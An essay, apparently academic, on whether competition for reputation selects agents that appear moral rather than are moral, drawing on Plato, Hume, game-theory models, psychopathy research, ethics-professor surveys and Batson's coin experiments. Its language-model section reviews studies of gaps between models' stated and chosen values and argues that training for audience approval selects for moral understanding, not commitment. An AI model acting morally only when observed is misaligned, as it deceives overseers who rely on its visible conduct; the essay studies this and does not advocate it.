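# Selection for appearing moral rather than being moral

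## Being moral, appearing moral, and the argument that selection favours appearance

Competition among agents who depend on each other's good opinion may select for appearing moral rather than being moral. People give help, trust and positions of responsibility to those they believe to be decent, and they base that belief on what they see and hear. Such competition rewards a good reputation, and it rewards good character only to the extent that the two go together. Philosophers have long disputed how closely they do, and biologists, psychologists and economists have taken up the question more recently. According to one pessimistic argument, the winners will be agents who understand morality well and use that understanding to manage what others think of them, without any commitment to acting on it in private.

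### Glaucon's challenge and the sensible knave

In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon raises the problem by asking Socrates what sort of good justice is. People want harmless pleasures for their own sake and health both for its own sake and for its consequences, but they put up with medical treatment only for its consequences. Socrates places justice with health. Glaucon answers that most people place it with medical treatment, as a burden they bear for rewards and a good reputation. He does not believe this himself, but he has never heard a satisfactory reply, so he makes the case as strongly as he can.

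Glaucon begins with a story about a shepherd in Lydia who takes a gold ring from a corpse and discovers that turning its setting inward makes him invisible. The shepherd joins the messengers who report to the king, seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the throne. Glaucon says that if a just man and an unjust man each had such a ring, both would behave alike. He adds that observers would think anyone who had the ring and still didn't take other people's property was a great fool, but would praise him to one another for fear of suffering injustice themselves.

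Glaucon then compares two whole lives. His perfectly unjust man knows what he can get away with and can talk his way out of a slip. Glaucon dismisses the wrongdoer who gets caught as a bungler, since "the height of injustice is to seem just without being so." He compares this man with a just man who has a reputation for the worst injustice. Glaucon takes away the just man's good name because, while he enjoys honours and gifts, nobody can tell whether he acts for the sake of justice or for the sake of the honours. The just man is tortured and executed, while the unjust man gets public office, a wife from any family he likes, business partners, victory in the courts and wealth.

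Those rewards make the passage relevant to selection, since they help decide who prospers and whom others imitate. But the comparison is lopsided and unrealistic, because few just people have a reputation for villainy. A more realistic test gives both people the same good reputation and lets them differ only in what they do unseen. Hume describes a similar case, the sensible knave, in *Conclusion*, the last section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). The knave accepts that honesty is the best policy as a general rule, but he thinks the rule has many exceptions, when a dishonest act would add considerably to his fortune without doing considerable harm to society. He keeps the rule and profits from the exceptions, which he can find without a magic ring because ordinary human affairs are imperfect.

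Hume admits that he can offer little to convince someone who feels no reluctance at the thought of villainy. Honest people, he says, value peace of mind and a satisfactory review of their own conduct above anything a knave can steal. He adds that knaves who mean to cheat in moderation and in secret tend to meet a temptation they can't resist, and then lose their reputation and all future trust. Of these two answers, only the second describes something that would stop the knave's policy from spreading. Peace of mind may be an excellent reason to be honest, but a knave who lacks it can still grow rich and be copied by others.

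A *committed agent* gives moral considerations weight for their own sake, and so acts on them even when nobody will find out. A *Machiavellian agent* acts morally only to the extent that doing so affects its reputation. Glaucon's unjust man and Hume's knave are both Machiavellian. The psychologist Daniel Batson describes much the same disposition as "moral hypocrisy", the motive to appear moral while avoiding, where possible, the sacrifices that being moral requires. A committed agent may also care about its reputation, but it differs from a Machiavellian agent in how it acts when its reputation is not at stake. Most people presumably fall between the two types.

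### Selection, reputation and the donor game

Selection here covers any process that spreads successful strategies, including imitation and learning as well as genetic inheritance. Nowak and Sigmund (2005) explain in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity* that evolutionary game theorists assume only that successful strategies spread in these ways, not that players are rational. Markets select when customers leave a distrusted firm and rivals copy a trusted one. Developers select when they decide which AI systems to copy and which to retrain. In each case, someone's judgement of an agent affects whether there will be more agents like it.

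An agent's reputation is what others believe about its character and past conduct, and act on when they deal with it. A good reputation can benefit the agent in two main ways. The first is *indirect reciprocity*, which the biologist Richard Alexander described. *Evolutionary Theories of Morality and the Manipulative Use of Signals* (Cronk, 1994) explains it with three people. A helps B because C is watching, and A hopes that C will later treat a generous person well. The second is *partner choice*. *Four Puzzles of Reputation-Based Cooperation* (Giardini, Balliet and colleagues, 2021) explains that models of indirect reciprocity pair people at random and let each decide whether to help, whereas in models of partner choice people pick their partners, and so compete to look like the most attractive one available.

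Researchers study indirect reciprocity with the donor game. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* (Milinski, 2016) describes a version that Milinski and Claus Wedekind ran with eight groups of ten Swiss students. A donor saw another player's record of giving and refusing, listed under a pseudonym, and could then pay 2 francs to give that player 4. The receiver could never repay the donor directly. In seven of the eight groups, players who received money had better records on average than those who received none.

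With the same stakes, reputation can make giving more profitable than refusing, but only if refusals become known often enough. Suppose that donors help everyone except those they know to have refused last time, and that three refusals in four become known. Someone who always gives pays 2 francs and receives 4, for a net gain of 2 a round. Someone who always refuses pays nothing but receives 4 francs only in the one round in four when the last refusal stayed hidden, for an average gain of 1 a round. In general, with cost *c*, benefit *b* and a probability *q* that a player's record is known, the giver earns *b* − *c* and the refuser (1 − *q*)*b*, so giving earns more when *q* > *c*/*b*. Nowak and Sigmund state this rule, and with these stakes *q* must exceed one half.

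Suppose another player can tell which choices will become known and gives only on those occasions. Its record stays clean, so it receives 4 francs every round. It pays 2 francs in three rounds out of four, an average of 1.50, and so earns 2.50 per round. This is (1 − *q*)*c*, or half a franc, more than the constant giver earns, and the gap closes only as *q* approaches 1. Observation makes helping more profitable than refusing, but selective helping is more profitable still. Players in the standard model cannot help selectively in this way because their strategies do not depend on whether anyone is watching. Nowak and Sigmund can therefore remark that a player who helps to protect its score and one who helps out of altruism have vastly different intentions but the same effect.

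A recent model lets the two kinds of occasion come apart. Barclay (2025), in *Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation*, considers an agent in a profitable partnership whose partner gets into trouble. Each round of cooperation is worth *b* − *c*, and the partnership continues from one round to the next with probability *w*. Rescuing the partner costs *a* and raises the chance that the partner stays available by Δ*w*. If the partner is lost, the agent can turn to a third party with probability *f*. When nobody will know about the rescue, it pays only if

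(1 − *f*) × Δ*w* × (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) > *a*.

As replacements become easier to find, *f* rises towards 1 and the left side falls towards zero. When the partner and the third party see what happens, the agent can lose both relationships by refusing. A higher *f* then strengthens the case for helping if the probability that observers hold a refusal against the agent exceeds Δ*w*/(1 − *w*), which it usually does. Barclay concludes that partner choice may produce "a superficial form of cooperation", in which partners help for show and leave when help is really needed.

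The result fits Glaucon's picture, but Barclay's model includes only self-interested agents, not committed ones. Even the secret help that disappears in the model was self-interested, since the agent was protecting a partner it profited from. Barclay has shown that choice among partners can widen the gap between seen and unseen conduct for self-interested agents, but not whether they would displace committed ones.

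### Function and motive

Baumard, André and Sperber (2013), in *A mutualistic approach to morality*, separate a "how" question, about the mental and social mechanisms that produce moral judgements, from a "why" question, about the fitness consequences that explain why humans have morality at all. An answer to one does not settle the other, so even if morality evolved because it earns a good reputation, it does not follow that people are moral in order to earn one.

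The usual comparison is with sexual desire. Its biological function is procreation, and it exists because ancestors who had it left more descendants. But people who feel it sincerely want sex and are seldom thinking about descendants, and many use contraception. In the same way, moral concern could exist because of the reputations it earned our ancestors, while its content is simply concern for other people or for fairness. Sperber and Baumard (2012), in *Moral Reputation*, accept that the function of moral behaviour may be to gain a good reputation as a cooperator, and suggest that the best way to get one may be to have genuine moral motives.

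So a reputational function doesn't settle whether the motive is moral. Selection favours whatever psychology secures a good reputation with the smallest loss of fitness, and that could be sincere concern or shrewd calculation. Anyone arguing for the Machiavellian agent has to show that calculation does this with a smaller loss than sincere concern.

### The argument in five premises

*Moral understanding* is the ability to tell what morality requires, explain why, and predict how others will judge an act. It does not imply a commitment to acting morally.

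1. An agent's success depends on others judging it to be moral.
2. Those who judge see evidence of commitment, and not commitment itself.
3. Moral understanding can exist without commitment.
4. Acting morally only where it shows is cheaper than acting morally throughout.
5. The saving exceeds the costs of concealment, error and detection.

So selection favours Machiavellian agents with good moral understanding.

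Understanding belongs in the conclusion because an agent with neither commitment nor understanding is Glaucon's bungler, who gives offence without noticing. Even the donor game takes some skill. Milinski describes an experiment in which one member of each group had secret instructions never to help anyone. Refusing to help such a person seems fair, but the other players penalised those who refused almost as often as if they were counting refusals and ignoring the reasons for them. The refusers gave more readily to everyone else, which makes little sense unless they expected the refusal to count against them. To avoid losing money in this game, a player needed to know not only what fairness permits but also how others would judge a refusal, so as to make up for it by giving more elsewhere or avoid it by giving to the free-rider.

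### Which premises are in dispute

Premise 1, that success depends on a moral reputation, may hold more in some societies than in others. Giardini and colleagues cite an analysis of ethnographic texts from 153 cultures that found substantial variation in what reputations are about. They also cite work in Dominica and Peru suggesting that a reputation for economic competence affected cooperation in more areas of life than a reputation for helpfulness did. Where that is so, selection would favour seeming capable more than seeming good. There is also little evidence from outside the laboratory. According to *Helping in humans and other animals*, a 2017 review, one key field study of indirect reciprocity shows only that people care about their reputations, not that others voluntarily reward people with good ones.

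Rival theories of morality also challenge premise 1. Cronk reviews Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson's proposal that punishment can sustain almost any behaviour that disadvantages the individual, provided that people also punish those who fail to punish. But punishers also act on what they can find out, which limits this challenge to the premise. Cultural group selection, the theory that moral rules spread because they help whole groups persist and grow, is a more serious rival. A group gains as much from its members' unseen honesty as from the honesty everyone sees, so competition between groups could favour commitment even where competition within them does not.

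Hardly anyone denies premise 2 as it stands, since nobody observes another person's motives directly. People disagree about how good the indirect evidence is. Cronk adopts a view from students of animal behaviour that signals are attempts to manipulate others rather than to inform them. On that view, moral talk is poor evidence of anything except what the speaker wants. But Giardini and colleagues point out that people look for the intention behind an act and can discount the act if they think the person is trying to make an impression. People also hear gossip about conduct they never saw, though gossip can be false or malicious.

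Philosophers disagree about premise 3, which separates understanding from commitment. Some hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong must have at least some motivation to avoid it, so a complete lack of commitment would show a defect in understanding. Others think a person can know exactly what is right and not care.

Premise 4, that an agent gains something by skipping sacrifices nobody would see, is plausible. How much it gains depends on how often such chances arise and how large the sacrifices are. People do respond to these chances. In a study that Milinski reports, twenty groups of six could pay into a common pool, sometimes under a name that followed them into later rounds of the donor game and sometimes under a name that did not. They paid in far more when the name would follow them. Yet in several other experiments, Nowak and Sigmund note, people gave even though they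 knew that nobody would learn of it.

The argument depends most on premise 5, and the earlier figures show how sensitive that premise is to mistakes. The selective player was half a franc a round ahead of the constant giver. Suppose it sometimes mistakes a watched occasion for an unwatched one. If an exposed refusal loses it one round's help, each mistake loses 4 francs and saves 2, so one mistake every four rounds erases its lead. If exposure loses it five rounds' help, each mistake loses 20 francs and saves 2, so one mistake every thirty-six rounds is enough. Hume's knave, who forfeits all future trust, can make even fewer. Sperber and Baumard challenge the argument at this premise. They doubt that anyone can calculate well enough, for long enough, to do better than a person who is simply honest. The losses also depend on the agents doing the judging, who may pool what they know, forgive,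 or be easy to fool, and on how many Machiavellian agents there already are to put them on their guard.

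## Understanding morality without caring about it

Premise 3, that moral understanding can exist without moral commitment, is partly empirical. Psychologists have looked for understanding without commitment in psychopathic offenders, and philosophers have looked for it in colleagues who teach ethics. More recently, researchers have compared what language models say about their values with what they choose.

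The argument still works even if some philosophers are right that sincere moral judgement always brings some motivation, because a good reputation doesn't depend on sincere judgement. An agent earns one by predicting which acts other people will condemn and, when asked for reasons, giving ones they accept. On those philosophers' view, an agent with no moral motivation is only predicting other people's judgements and repeating them, but it may do both very well.

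An agent whose conduct falls short of its stated principles may be weakly committed to them, giving moral considerations some weight but often letting comfort, money or habit outweigh them. It may have no commitment at all, like the Machiavellian agent. Or it may have a shallow understanding of morality, knowing the accepted answers to familiar questions but getting unfamiliar ones wrong. These conditions can look alike on a questionnaire, but they lead to different conduct. A weakly committed agent does the right thing more often when doing so requires little sacrifice, even in private. An agent with no commitment does the right thing in private only by accident or for some other gain. An agent with shallow understanding makes mistakes in public too, where it has every reason to get things right.

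### Psychopathic offenders

Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose signs include callousness, superficial charm, lack of remorse and poor impulse control. Clinicians usually assess offenders for it with Robert Hare's Psychopathy Checklist, which they score from interviews and case files.

Neil Levy's *Psychopaths and blame* (2014) describes early evidence suggesting that psychopaths do not fully understand morality. Researchers ask whether an act would still be wrong if someone in authority allowed it. Children as young as three say that talking in class is fine if the teacher permits it, but that pulling hair is still wrong. The psychologist James Blair tested a small sample of psychopaths, who tended to say that every act would be wrong even with permission. One explanation is that they feel no empathy for the victim and so cannot see what makes hair-pulling different. But a prisoner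 who hopes to look reformed would also say that every act is wrong.

Eyal Aharoni and colleagues tried to rule this out in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012). They gave the task to 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy, in a forced-choice form that made it harder to look good by condemning every act. A prisoner's total psychopathy score did not predict success, but IQ and some components of psychopathy did. The researchers concluded only that there is too little evidence to say psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

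Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser reached the bolder conclusion stated in the title of their 2010 paper, *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*. They compared 14 psychopathic patients at a Dutch forensic hospital with 23 other offenders there and 35 men without convictions. Each man answered 21 dilemmas about harming someone, usually to save others. Seven involved impersonal harm, such as diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, and fourteen involved personal harm, such as pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. All three groups accepted impersonal harm more readily, and their answers did not differ significantly. On a questionnaire, the psychopaths also rated things like keeping promises and not stealing about as important as the others did. Yet in a separate stress test, the psychopaths were the only group whose stress hormone level did not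 rise.

Cima and colleagues tested only 14 psychopaths, so they could easily have missed a real difference. On four of the eleven dilemmas about harming someone up close to benefit others, the psychopaths accepted the harm 20 to 40 percentage points more often, and even that was not statistically significant. Such dilemmas also don't test much moral knowledge, since thoughtful people disagree about whether to push a man to his death to save others.

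The wording of the question may also matter. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013) gave 102 French students ten dilemmas and asked both whether the act was acceptable and whether they would do it. Students with more psychopathic traits were more willing to sacrifice one person for several, but no more likely to call it acceptable. The effect on choice only just reached significance, and the participants were students, mostly women, rather than offenders. Still, the result is what we would expect if people with more psychopathic traits judge normally but care less. According to *Rational, emotional, or both?*, other researchers have found the same split and have also found that moral conflicts feel less unpleasant to psychopathic people. Tassy and colleagues thought this split could also explain the Dutch result,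 because the Dutch team had asked for a judgement. But Cima and colleagues record their question as "Would you X?", so the two studies disagree about what psychopathic people say they would do.

*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Psychopathy correlated at 0.16 with willingness to sacrifice one person to save several, and at 0.10 with less advanced moral reasoning, measured by tests that mostly ask people to rank the reasons for and against an act such as stealing a drug to save one's wife. The larger correlation accounts for less than 3% of the variation between people, and the link almost disappeared in the unpublished studies. Marshall and colleagues suggest that psychopathic people may understand morality without caring about it, and so seem morally normal to observers.

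Psychopaths might have passed these tests by giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. That would be a serious problem for a clinician trying to find out what they really believe, but it would also be evidence that they have the skill the selection argument is about, since faking the approved answer requires knowing what it is.

There is better reason to doubt that the skill is complete. *Beyond Trolleyology* reviews research using newer dilemmas that let researchers separately estimate people's sensitivity to consequences, their sensitivity to moral norms, and their preference for doing nothing. People with more psychopathic traits were less sensitive to moral norms, with a correlation of −0.45, far stronger than the pooled figures from older tests. In one of these studies, some participants said whether they found the acts acceptable and others said whether society would.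 Psychopathic traits were associated with unusual answers about norms in both conditions. People with these traits therefore seem to misjudge other people's standards as well as hold different ones, and a Machiavellian agent would need to avoid that mistake. However, the participants were American online workers, and careless answering would also make people look insensitive to norms.

Gaps in moral understanding may be quite specific. In *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, Cardinale and Marsh (2015) found in three studies that psychopathy impaired judgements about frightening people but barely affected judgements about hurting them physically. Someone with this pattern could know not to hit a colleague and still misjudge how others at work will react to a threat.

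In psychopathy, commitment is weak or absent, while understanding is close to normal on familiar questions and shallower elsewhere. This is good support for premise 3, but it is not evidence that people with this combination prosper. The psychopaths in the Dutch study had convictions for murder, sexual offences, assault and theft, so they are closer to Glaucon's bungler than to his perfectly unjust man. Poor impulse control is part of the disorder, and managing a reputation takes patience. Less impulsive psychopaths may do better, at least while they are rare enough that few people are on guard, but studies that recruit in prisons will include few of them.

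### Ethics professors

Professors of ethics reason about morality for a living. In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust examined whether they also behave better than other professors. They surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments, all in the United States. The survey covered eight issues, including voting, eating meat, giving to charity, keeping in touch with one's mother and answering students' emails. The ethicists held stricter views on some of these. About 60% of them thought it wrong to eat the meat of mammals regularly, compared with 19% of the professors outside philosophy. Yet 37% of the ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, a share not reliably lower than in the other groups. On no issue did ethicists behave clearly better than both comparison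 groups.

Besides asking professors about their own behavior, Schwitzgebel and Rust sent them emails that appeared to come from students. About six in ten professors in each group replied. With other colleagues, they sat in on philosophy conferences and recorded how often people talked during presentations, let the door slam or left litter. Audiences at ethics sessions were no more considerate than others, except that those at environmental ethics sessions left less litter. Schwitzgebel had earlier found that ethics books were more likely to be missing from academic libraries than comparable philosophy books, though nobody knows who took them.

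In 2019, Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner published a repeat of the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. Ethicists again behaved no better on most issues, and this time they did not consistently hold stricter views either. Vegetarianism was an exception, since the ethicists objected more to eating meat and reported eating less of it.

Weak commitment to morality explains ethicists' behavior more simply than a complete lack of commitment does. They behaved about as well as their peers, and the American gap between principle and practice on meat arose because their standards were higher. A philosopher who becomes convinced that eating meat is wrong gains a reason to stop, but that reason has to outweigh appetite and habit. How often it does seems to depend on the subject. In the American survey, ethicists had the closest match of the three groups between principle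 and practice on voting, and the loosest on charity.

The comparison also doesn't show what these people would have been like if they had studied something else. Perhaps ethics attracts people who find it hard to be good. But observers deciding whom to trust only need to know whether skill at moral argument predicts good conduct, and among professors it hardly does.

### Language models

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, cite evidence that people rate language models' moral advice at least as highly as that of professional ethicists. The models might produce such advice by repeating phrases from their training text, with very little understanding. Yu and colleagues tested this by examining the internal activity of 14 models. They found separate patterns for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, which matched how human readers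 had labelled Reddit posts. When they strengthened one of these patterns, the model's moral judgements shifted in the expected direction. The models evidently use moral concepts and don't just recite moral words, but a system can have a working concept of fairness without caring about it.

In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) compared the values that ten models professed with the values they chose. The models included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. Each filled in a standard questionnaire about ten broad values, such as benevolence, security, tradition and power. It then answered questions based on 3,000 Reddit posts, most of them from people seeking advice, by choosing among four courses of action that expressed different values. The models' professed and chosen values correlated only weakly, at 0.32 on average. The correlation was only slightly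 higher, at 0.41, for the 47 people whose answers the researchers analysed.

Despite the title, participants in this experiment only answered questions, and the models were not choosing between right and wrong. Someone who values independence may still advise a stranger with debts to put security first. The ten models made nearly identical choices, and the average profile of their choices had a correlation of 0.99 with that of the human participants, which suggests that some options were simply better advice. If so, we may learn very little about anyone's commitment from the weak match with the questionnaire. The human answers were also noisy, since people who saw the same question twice gave the same answer only 69% of the time.

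In a second test, Huang and colleagues named a value and asked four of the models to pick the action that expressed it. The models were right 88.7% of the time. When told to answer as a person who held that value, they became less accurate, by at most 6.6 points. The researchers attribute the drop to unwillingness, though confusion about the role is just as likely. The high score is more relevant to premise 3, because a model that can identify which act a set of values favours has much of what it needs to predict approval.

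*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025) studied altruism in 24 models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The models rated themselves on 15 statements about altruism, averaging 77.5% of the way up the scale. They also made 17 choices between a selfish option and an unselfish one, three times each, and chose the unselfish one 65.6% of the time. The gap between self-ratings and choices varied widely across models. Grok 4 Fast scored 89% for its self-rating and 56% for its choices, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81% and 85%.

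Andric calls the average difference a "virtue signaling gap", but the two percentages measure different things. A model that rates itself 5.65 on a scale from 1 to 7 has not predicted that it will choose the unselfish option 77.5% of the time. Andric acknowledges that the models were also advising a friend, not giving up anything themselves. In one scenario the friend could swim out to a drowning stranger or wait for help, and telling a friend to wait is hardly selfish. In a pilot study that offered a balanced third option, every model chose it every time. Comparing the models with each other avoids the problem of units. Those with higher self-ratings tended to make more unselfish choices, but with only 24 models, the correlation of 0.36 could easily be chance.

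Both experiments found inconsistency between two kinds of answer, but weak measures may have produced much of it. Neither could have detected a lack of moral commitment, because the models had nothing to lose and the researchers did not vary whether the models believed they were being watched. The models tested are also at least a generation behind current ones. The evidence does establish that language models understand a good deal about morality, whatever they do or don't care about. Developers who train a model to win over an audience select directly for that understanding, but they select for commitment only as far as the audience can detect it.

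### What a Machiavellian agent gains from understanding

The argument also needs an explanation of why selection would make Machiavellian agents good at moral thinking, when a few rules of thumb might be enough.

Rules of thumb are poor predictors of blame. People excuse some lies and resent some truths, and they take account of motives, relationships and what else the person could have done. Suppose that an agent has ten chances to skip a sacrifice, each of which would cost it 2. Observers see what it does every time. In five cases they would accept its excuse, and in the other five they would blame it, which would cost it 10 each time. If it skips all ten sacrifices it saves 20 and loses 50, so an agent that cannot tell the cases apart does best to make every sacrifice. An agent that classifies them all correctly skips five and gains 10. If it classifies each case correctly with probability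 *a*, its expected gain is

10*a* − 40(1 − *a*) = 50*a* − 40,

which is positive only when *a* is above 0.8. An agent that is right 70% of the time loses 5, and would be better off behaving well throughout. On these figures a little moral understanding is worse than useless to a Machiavellian agent that acts on it, while a lot of understanding pays.

An agent who argues well can also persuade observers to excuse some acts they would otherwise blame. Glaucon gave his unjust man this ability by making him a persuasive speaker. Ethicists again provide some evidence that skilled reasoners can find principles to suit verdicts they have already reached. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman presented philosophers and other people with moral dilemmas in varying orders. The order affected the philosophers' verdicts about as much as anyone else's. It also affected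 which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, as if they had picked principles to fit the verdicts they had just given. Presumably none of them meant to deceive anyone, but a person who did could use the same skill.

Hume's knave especially needs to understand morality, because he profits from the exceptions to honesty. Someone who knows why people value a rule can work out when breaking it will seem reasonable. For example, a promise may lapse if the other side lied to obtain it, and an emergency may justify taking what belongs to someone else. Committed agents also rely on such exceptions, but they care whether an exception really applies, while the knave is concerned with whether others will believe it does.

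Moral understanding helps committed agents in other ways too, since a well-meaning person who cannot predict how others will react offends people and gets blamed for it. Selection for moral understanding therefore does not in itself select against commitment. It gives the Machiavellian agent an advantage only where observers accept excuses that a committed agent would be unwilling to use.

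## Moral hypocrisy in Batson's experiments

People can give moral answers on a questionnaire without giving anything up, so questionnaires reveal little about what they do when acting morally requires a sacrifice and nobody is watching. Daniel Batson and his colleagues at the University of Kansas gave students something to gain from an unfair choice and left them alone to make it. They wanted to separate moral hypocrisy from *moral integrity*, Batson's term for the motive to actually be moral. *Moral masquerades* (Batson, 2008), which looks back on a decade of this work, reports considerable evidence of hypocrisy and little of integrity. If Batson is right, the motive that the selection argument predicts is common among ordinary people.

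### Two tasks and a coin

Sie (2015) describes the procedure in *Moral Hypocrisy and Acting for Reasons*. The experimenter tells a student that the study is about rewards and performance, and that there are two tasks. The easy task earns a raffle ticket with a chance of winning 30 dollars, while the tedious one earns nothing. The student must take one task and give the other to a second participant, who will never meet her or learn that anyone made a choice. This second participant does not actually exist. The student decides alone, behind a closed door. Afterwards she says what the most moral way to assign the tasks would have been, and rates how morally right her own way was from 1 to 9.

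*In a Very Different Voice* (Batson, 1997) reported three small studies with 80 female undergraduates in all. In Study 1, the experimenters did not mention morality before participants chose. Sixteen of the 20 participants took the better task, and only one said afterwards that this was moral. These students were selfish, but they hardly count as hypocrites, since nearly all admitted they had not done the moral thing.

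In Study 2, the experimenters gave participants a way to seem fair. They said that most people thought it fairest to give both participants an equal chance at the better task, and they provided a coin for anyone who wanted to use it. Ten of the 20 flipped the coin, and nine of those ten took the better task. If all ten had followed a fair coin, the probability of nine or more getting the better task would have been 11/1,024, or about 1 in 93. It is much more likely that some lost the toss and took the better task anyway.

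The experimenters did not see the tosses, but we can estimate how many people cheated. Suppose that half of those who flip lose, that all the winners keep the better task, and that a fraction *x* of the losers take it too. The share of flippers who end up with the better task is then

*f* = ½ + ½*x*, so *x* = 2*f* − 1.

With *f* at 0.9, *x* is 0.8, so about four of the five expected losers cheated, which is only about four of the 20 people. Nine of the ten who didn't flip the coin also took the better task, so about twice as many people were selfish without pretence as cheated.

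Participants who flipped the coin thought better of themselves than those who did not, or at least said they did. Sie reports that their moral ratings averaged 7.11, compared with 3.56 for those who did not use the coin. In Study 3, participants could let the experimenter assign the tasks, and they were significantly more likely to accept the assignment when it gave them the better task.

Sie also describes a version in which the other participant would learn how the student had made the decision. Coin use rose to 80%, but just as many people as before ended up with the better task. The other participant would hear about the coin but could not check how it landed, so being observed made people more likely to flip it but no fairer. As premise 4 describes, people gave up less by acting morally only where others could see it. In another version, poor performance could bring electric shocks.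 Only 30% then used the coin, and everyone took the better task.

### The labelled coin and the mirror

Someone who loses the toss and takes the better task can still think well of herself if she misreads the result, perhaps by deciding after the coin lands that heads meant she would win, or if she avoids comparing what she did with what she thinks is right. In *Moral Hypocrisy*, Batson, Thompson and colleagues (1999) tried to find out which of these people do.

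Batson's team first labelled the coin to show which side gave the better task to the participant and which gave it to the other person. The results were just as unfair as before, so confusion about what the toss had decided, whether honest or self-serving, can't explain the unfairness.

In the next study, some participants made the choice in front of a mirror. Earlier researchers had found that people cheat less on tests when they can see themselves, apparently because a mirror draws attention to their own standards. Of the participants who flipped the coin in front of the mirror, only half took the better task, as chance would predict. Batson and colleagues concluded that people normally cheat by avoiding comparing their conduct with their standards. In their view, the mirror made participants compare the two, so they had to be fair to appear fair to themselves.

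In a third study, however, when nobody had reminded participants of the moral standard beforehand, the mirror led to less moral behaviour and changed what people said the standard was. Four of those facing the mirror said that the most moral choice was to give oneself the better task, and five said that no way of dividing the tasks was morally right. Batson and colleagues took this as another form of hypocrisy, in which people adjust the standard to fit the act.

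Batson, Thompson and Chen (2002), in *Moral hypocrisy: addressing some alternatives*, tested whether people had ignored the coin only because the social standard was not prominent enough, and found no support for this. They also tested whether the high moral ratings came from people who had won the toss honestly. Sie explains that the experimenters identified cheats using coloured labels, which they could see through a tiny opening in the paper covering a window. The cheats still rated their own morality at 5.56 on average, compared with 3.89 for people who took the better task without flipping.

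### Larger samples and low stakes

These conclusions depended on very small groups of students. In a master's thesis at Michigan State University, *Social Observation and Moral Hypocrisy*, Defever (2016) repeated the experiment with Batson's materials and 161 students, and filmed how each coin landed. Of the 81 students who flipped, 57 (70%) took the better task. If everyone had followed the coin, a result that lopsided would occur less than once in a thousand experiments, so Defever confirmed that some people cheat.

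But the effect of the mirror did not replicate. Among participants who flipped the coin, 68% took the better task with no mirror, 73% with one mirror, and 70% with thirteen mirrors around them. In the original study, only ten people flipped the coin in front of the mirror, and five of them took the better task. If the true rate were 70%, five or fewer out of ten would do so about 15% of the time. The main evidence that cheats avoid comparing their conduct with their standards may therefore have been due to chance.

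Defever's results also cast doubt on whether cheats feel moral. The 16 students who lost the toss but took the better task anyway gave their morality an average rating of 5.06, compared with 4.32 for the 63 who took it without flipping. That difference could easily be chance in groups of this size. Those who won the toss and took the better task rated themselves at 7.71, so the higher ratings among students who flipped came mostly from those who had followed the result. Thirteen of the 16 cheats said the most moral method was to flip a coin or give the better task away, so they evidently knew they had fallen short.

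Dong, van Prooijen and van Lange (2019), in *Self-enhancement in moral hypocrisy*, recruited adults online instead of students and asked them to divide a 5-minute and a 20-minute arithmetic task. In the two studies where people flipped their own coin, 68% of 101 flippers and 69% of 242 took the short task. By the formula above, about two in five losers cheated in these studies and in Defever's, half the rate in Batson's. When Dong and colleagues led participants to feel morally superior to others, fewer openly took the short task, but those who chose the coin were no less likely to cheat.

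The low stakes make the results harder to interpret. People may excuse themselves for taking a raffle ticket or a quarter of an hour from a stranger because the loss is small. But the sacrifice is also small, so people who refuse to make it seem to have little commitment to acting morally. The version with electric shocks suggests that higher stakes produce more selfishness but less hypocrisy, because fewer people flip the coin.

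### Planned cheating or a change of mind

Batson's account suggests that people who flip the coin already intend to ignore it if they lose. Stephanie Lin and the Stanford psychologist Dale Miller think most people mean to follow the coin and look for an excuse only after losing. Lin describes their four studies in *We All Want to Be Good* (INSEAD Knowledge).

In the first study, people rated how happy they would be with each possible outcome on a 7-point scale. Winning the better task by a coin toss scored highest, at 5.91. Simply taking it scored 5.24, and losing it by a toss scored 3.58. Lin and Miller conclude that people flip in the hope of getting the better task with a clear conscience. But winning and losing average about 4.75, less than simply taking the task, so this hope cannot fully explain why people flip. They must also value fairness, overrate their luck, or think they could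 ignore a bad result.

The second study tested that last possibility by making the randomiser's result final. The better task came with a possible 10-dollar bonus, yet 495 of 804 participants (62%) let the randomiser decide who would get that task. Nobody who uses a coin only to cheat would do that. In the fourth study, participants could overrule the randomiser, and 54% used it. If most of them had been planning to cheat, the randomiser should have been more popular than in the second study. The comparison is rough because the two studies differed in other ways.

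Many of the people who lost in the fourth study cheated. Among those who went on to assign the tasks, supposedly according to the randomiser's result, about half took the better task for themselves. Others un-clicked the randomiser, as though they had never used it, and then took the better task. Winners were much less likely to un-click it, so carelessness does not explain the un-clicking. The losers' excuse may have been that they never had to use the randomiser. In Lin and Miller's third study, people thought it more justifiable to ignore a toss that had been optional, presumably because the person could have taken the better task from the start.

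According to Sie, Batson's group once gave participants the further option of having the experimenter flip the coin, which left no room for cheating. Of those who decided to use a coin, 80% chose to have the experimenter flip it. When the dull task carried a threat of mild electric shocks, that figure fell to 25%, and half of all participants took the better task without using a coin. Batson's group called this "overpowered integrity", meaning that people intend to be fair but abandon that intention when the consequences for themselves are bad enough.

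The binding toss is the best evidence against Batson's original account, because the two explanations predict different behaviour there. But it does not prove moral commitment. Lin and Miller could see who accepted the toss, and had just reminded participants that it was the fairest method. A Machiavellian agent might give up half its chance of a small bonus to look fair to them.

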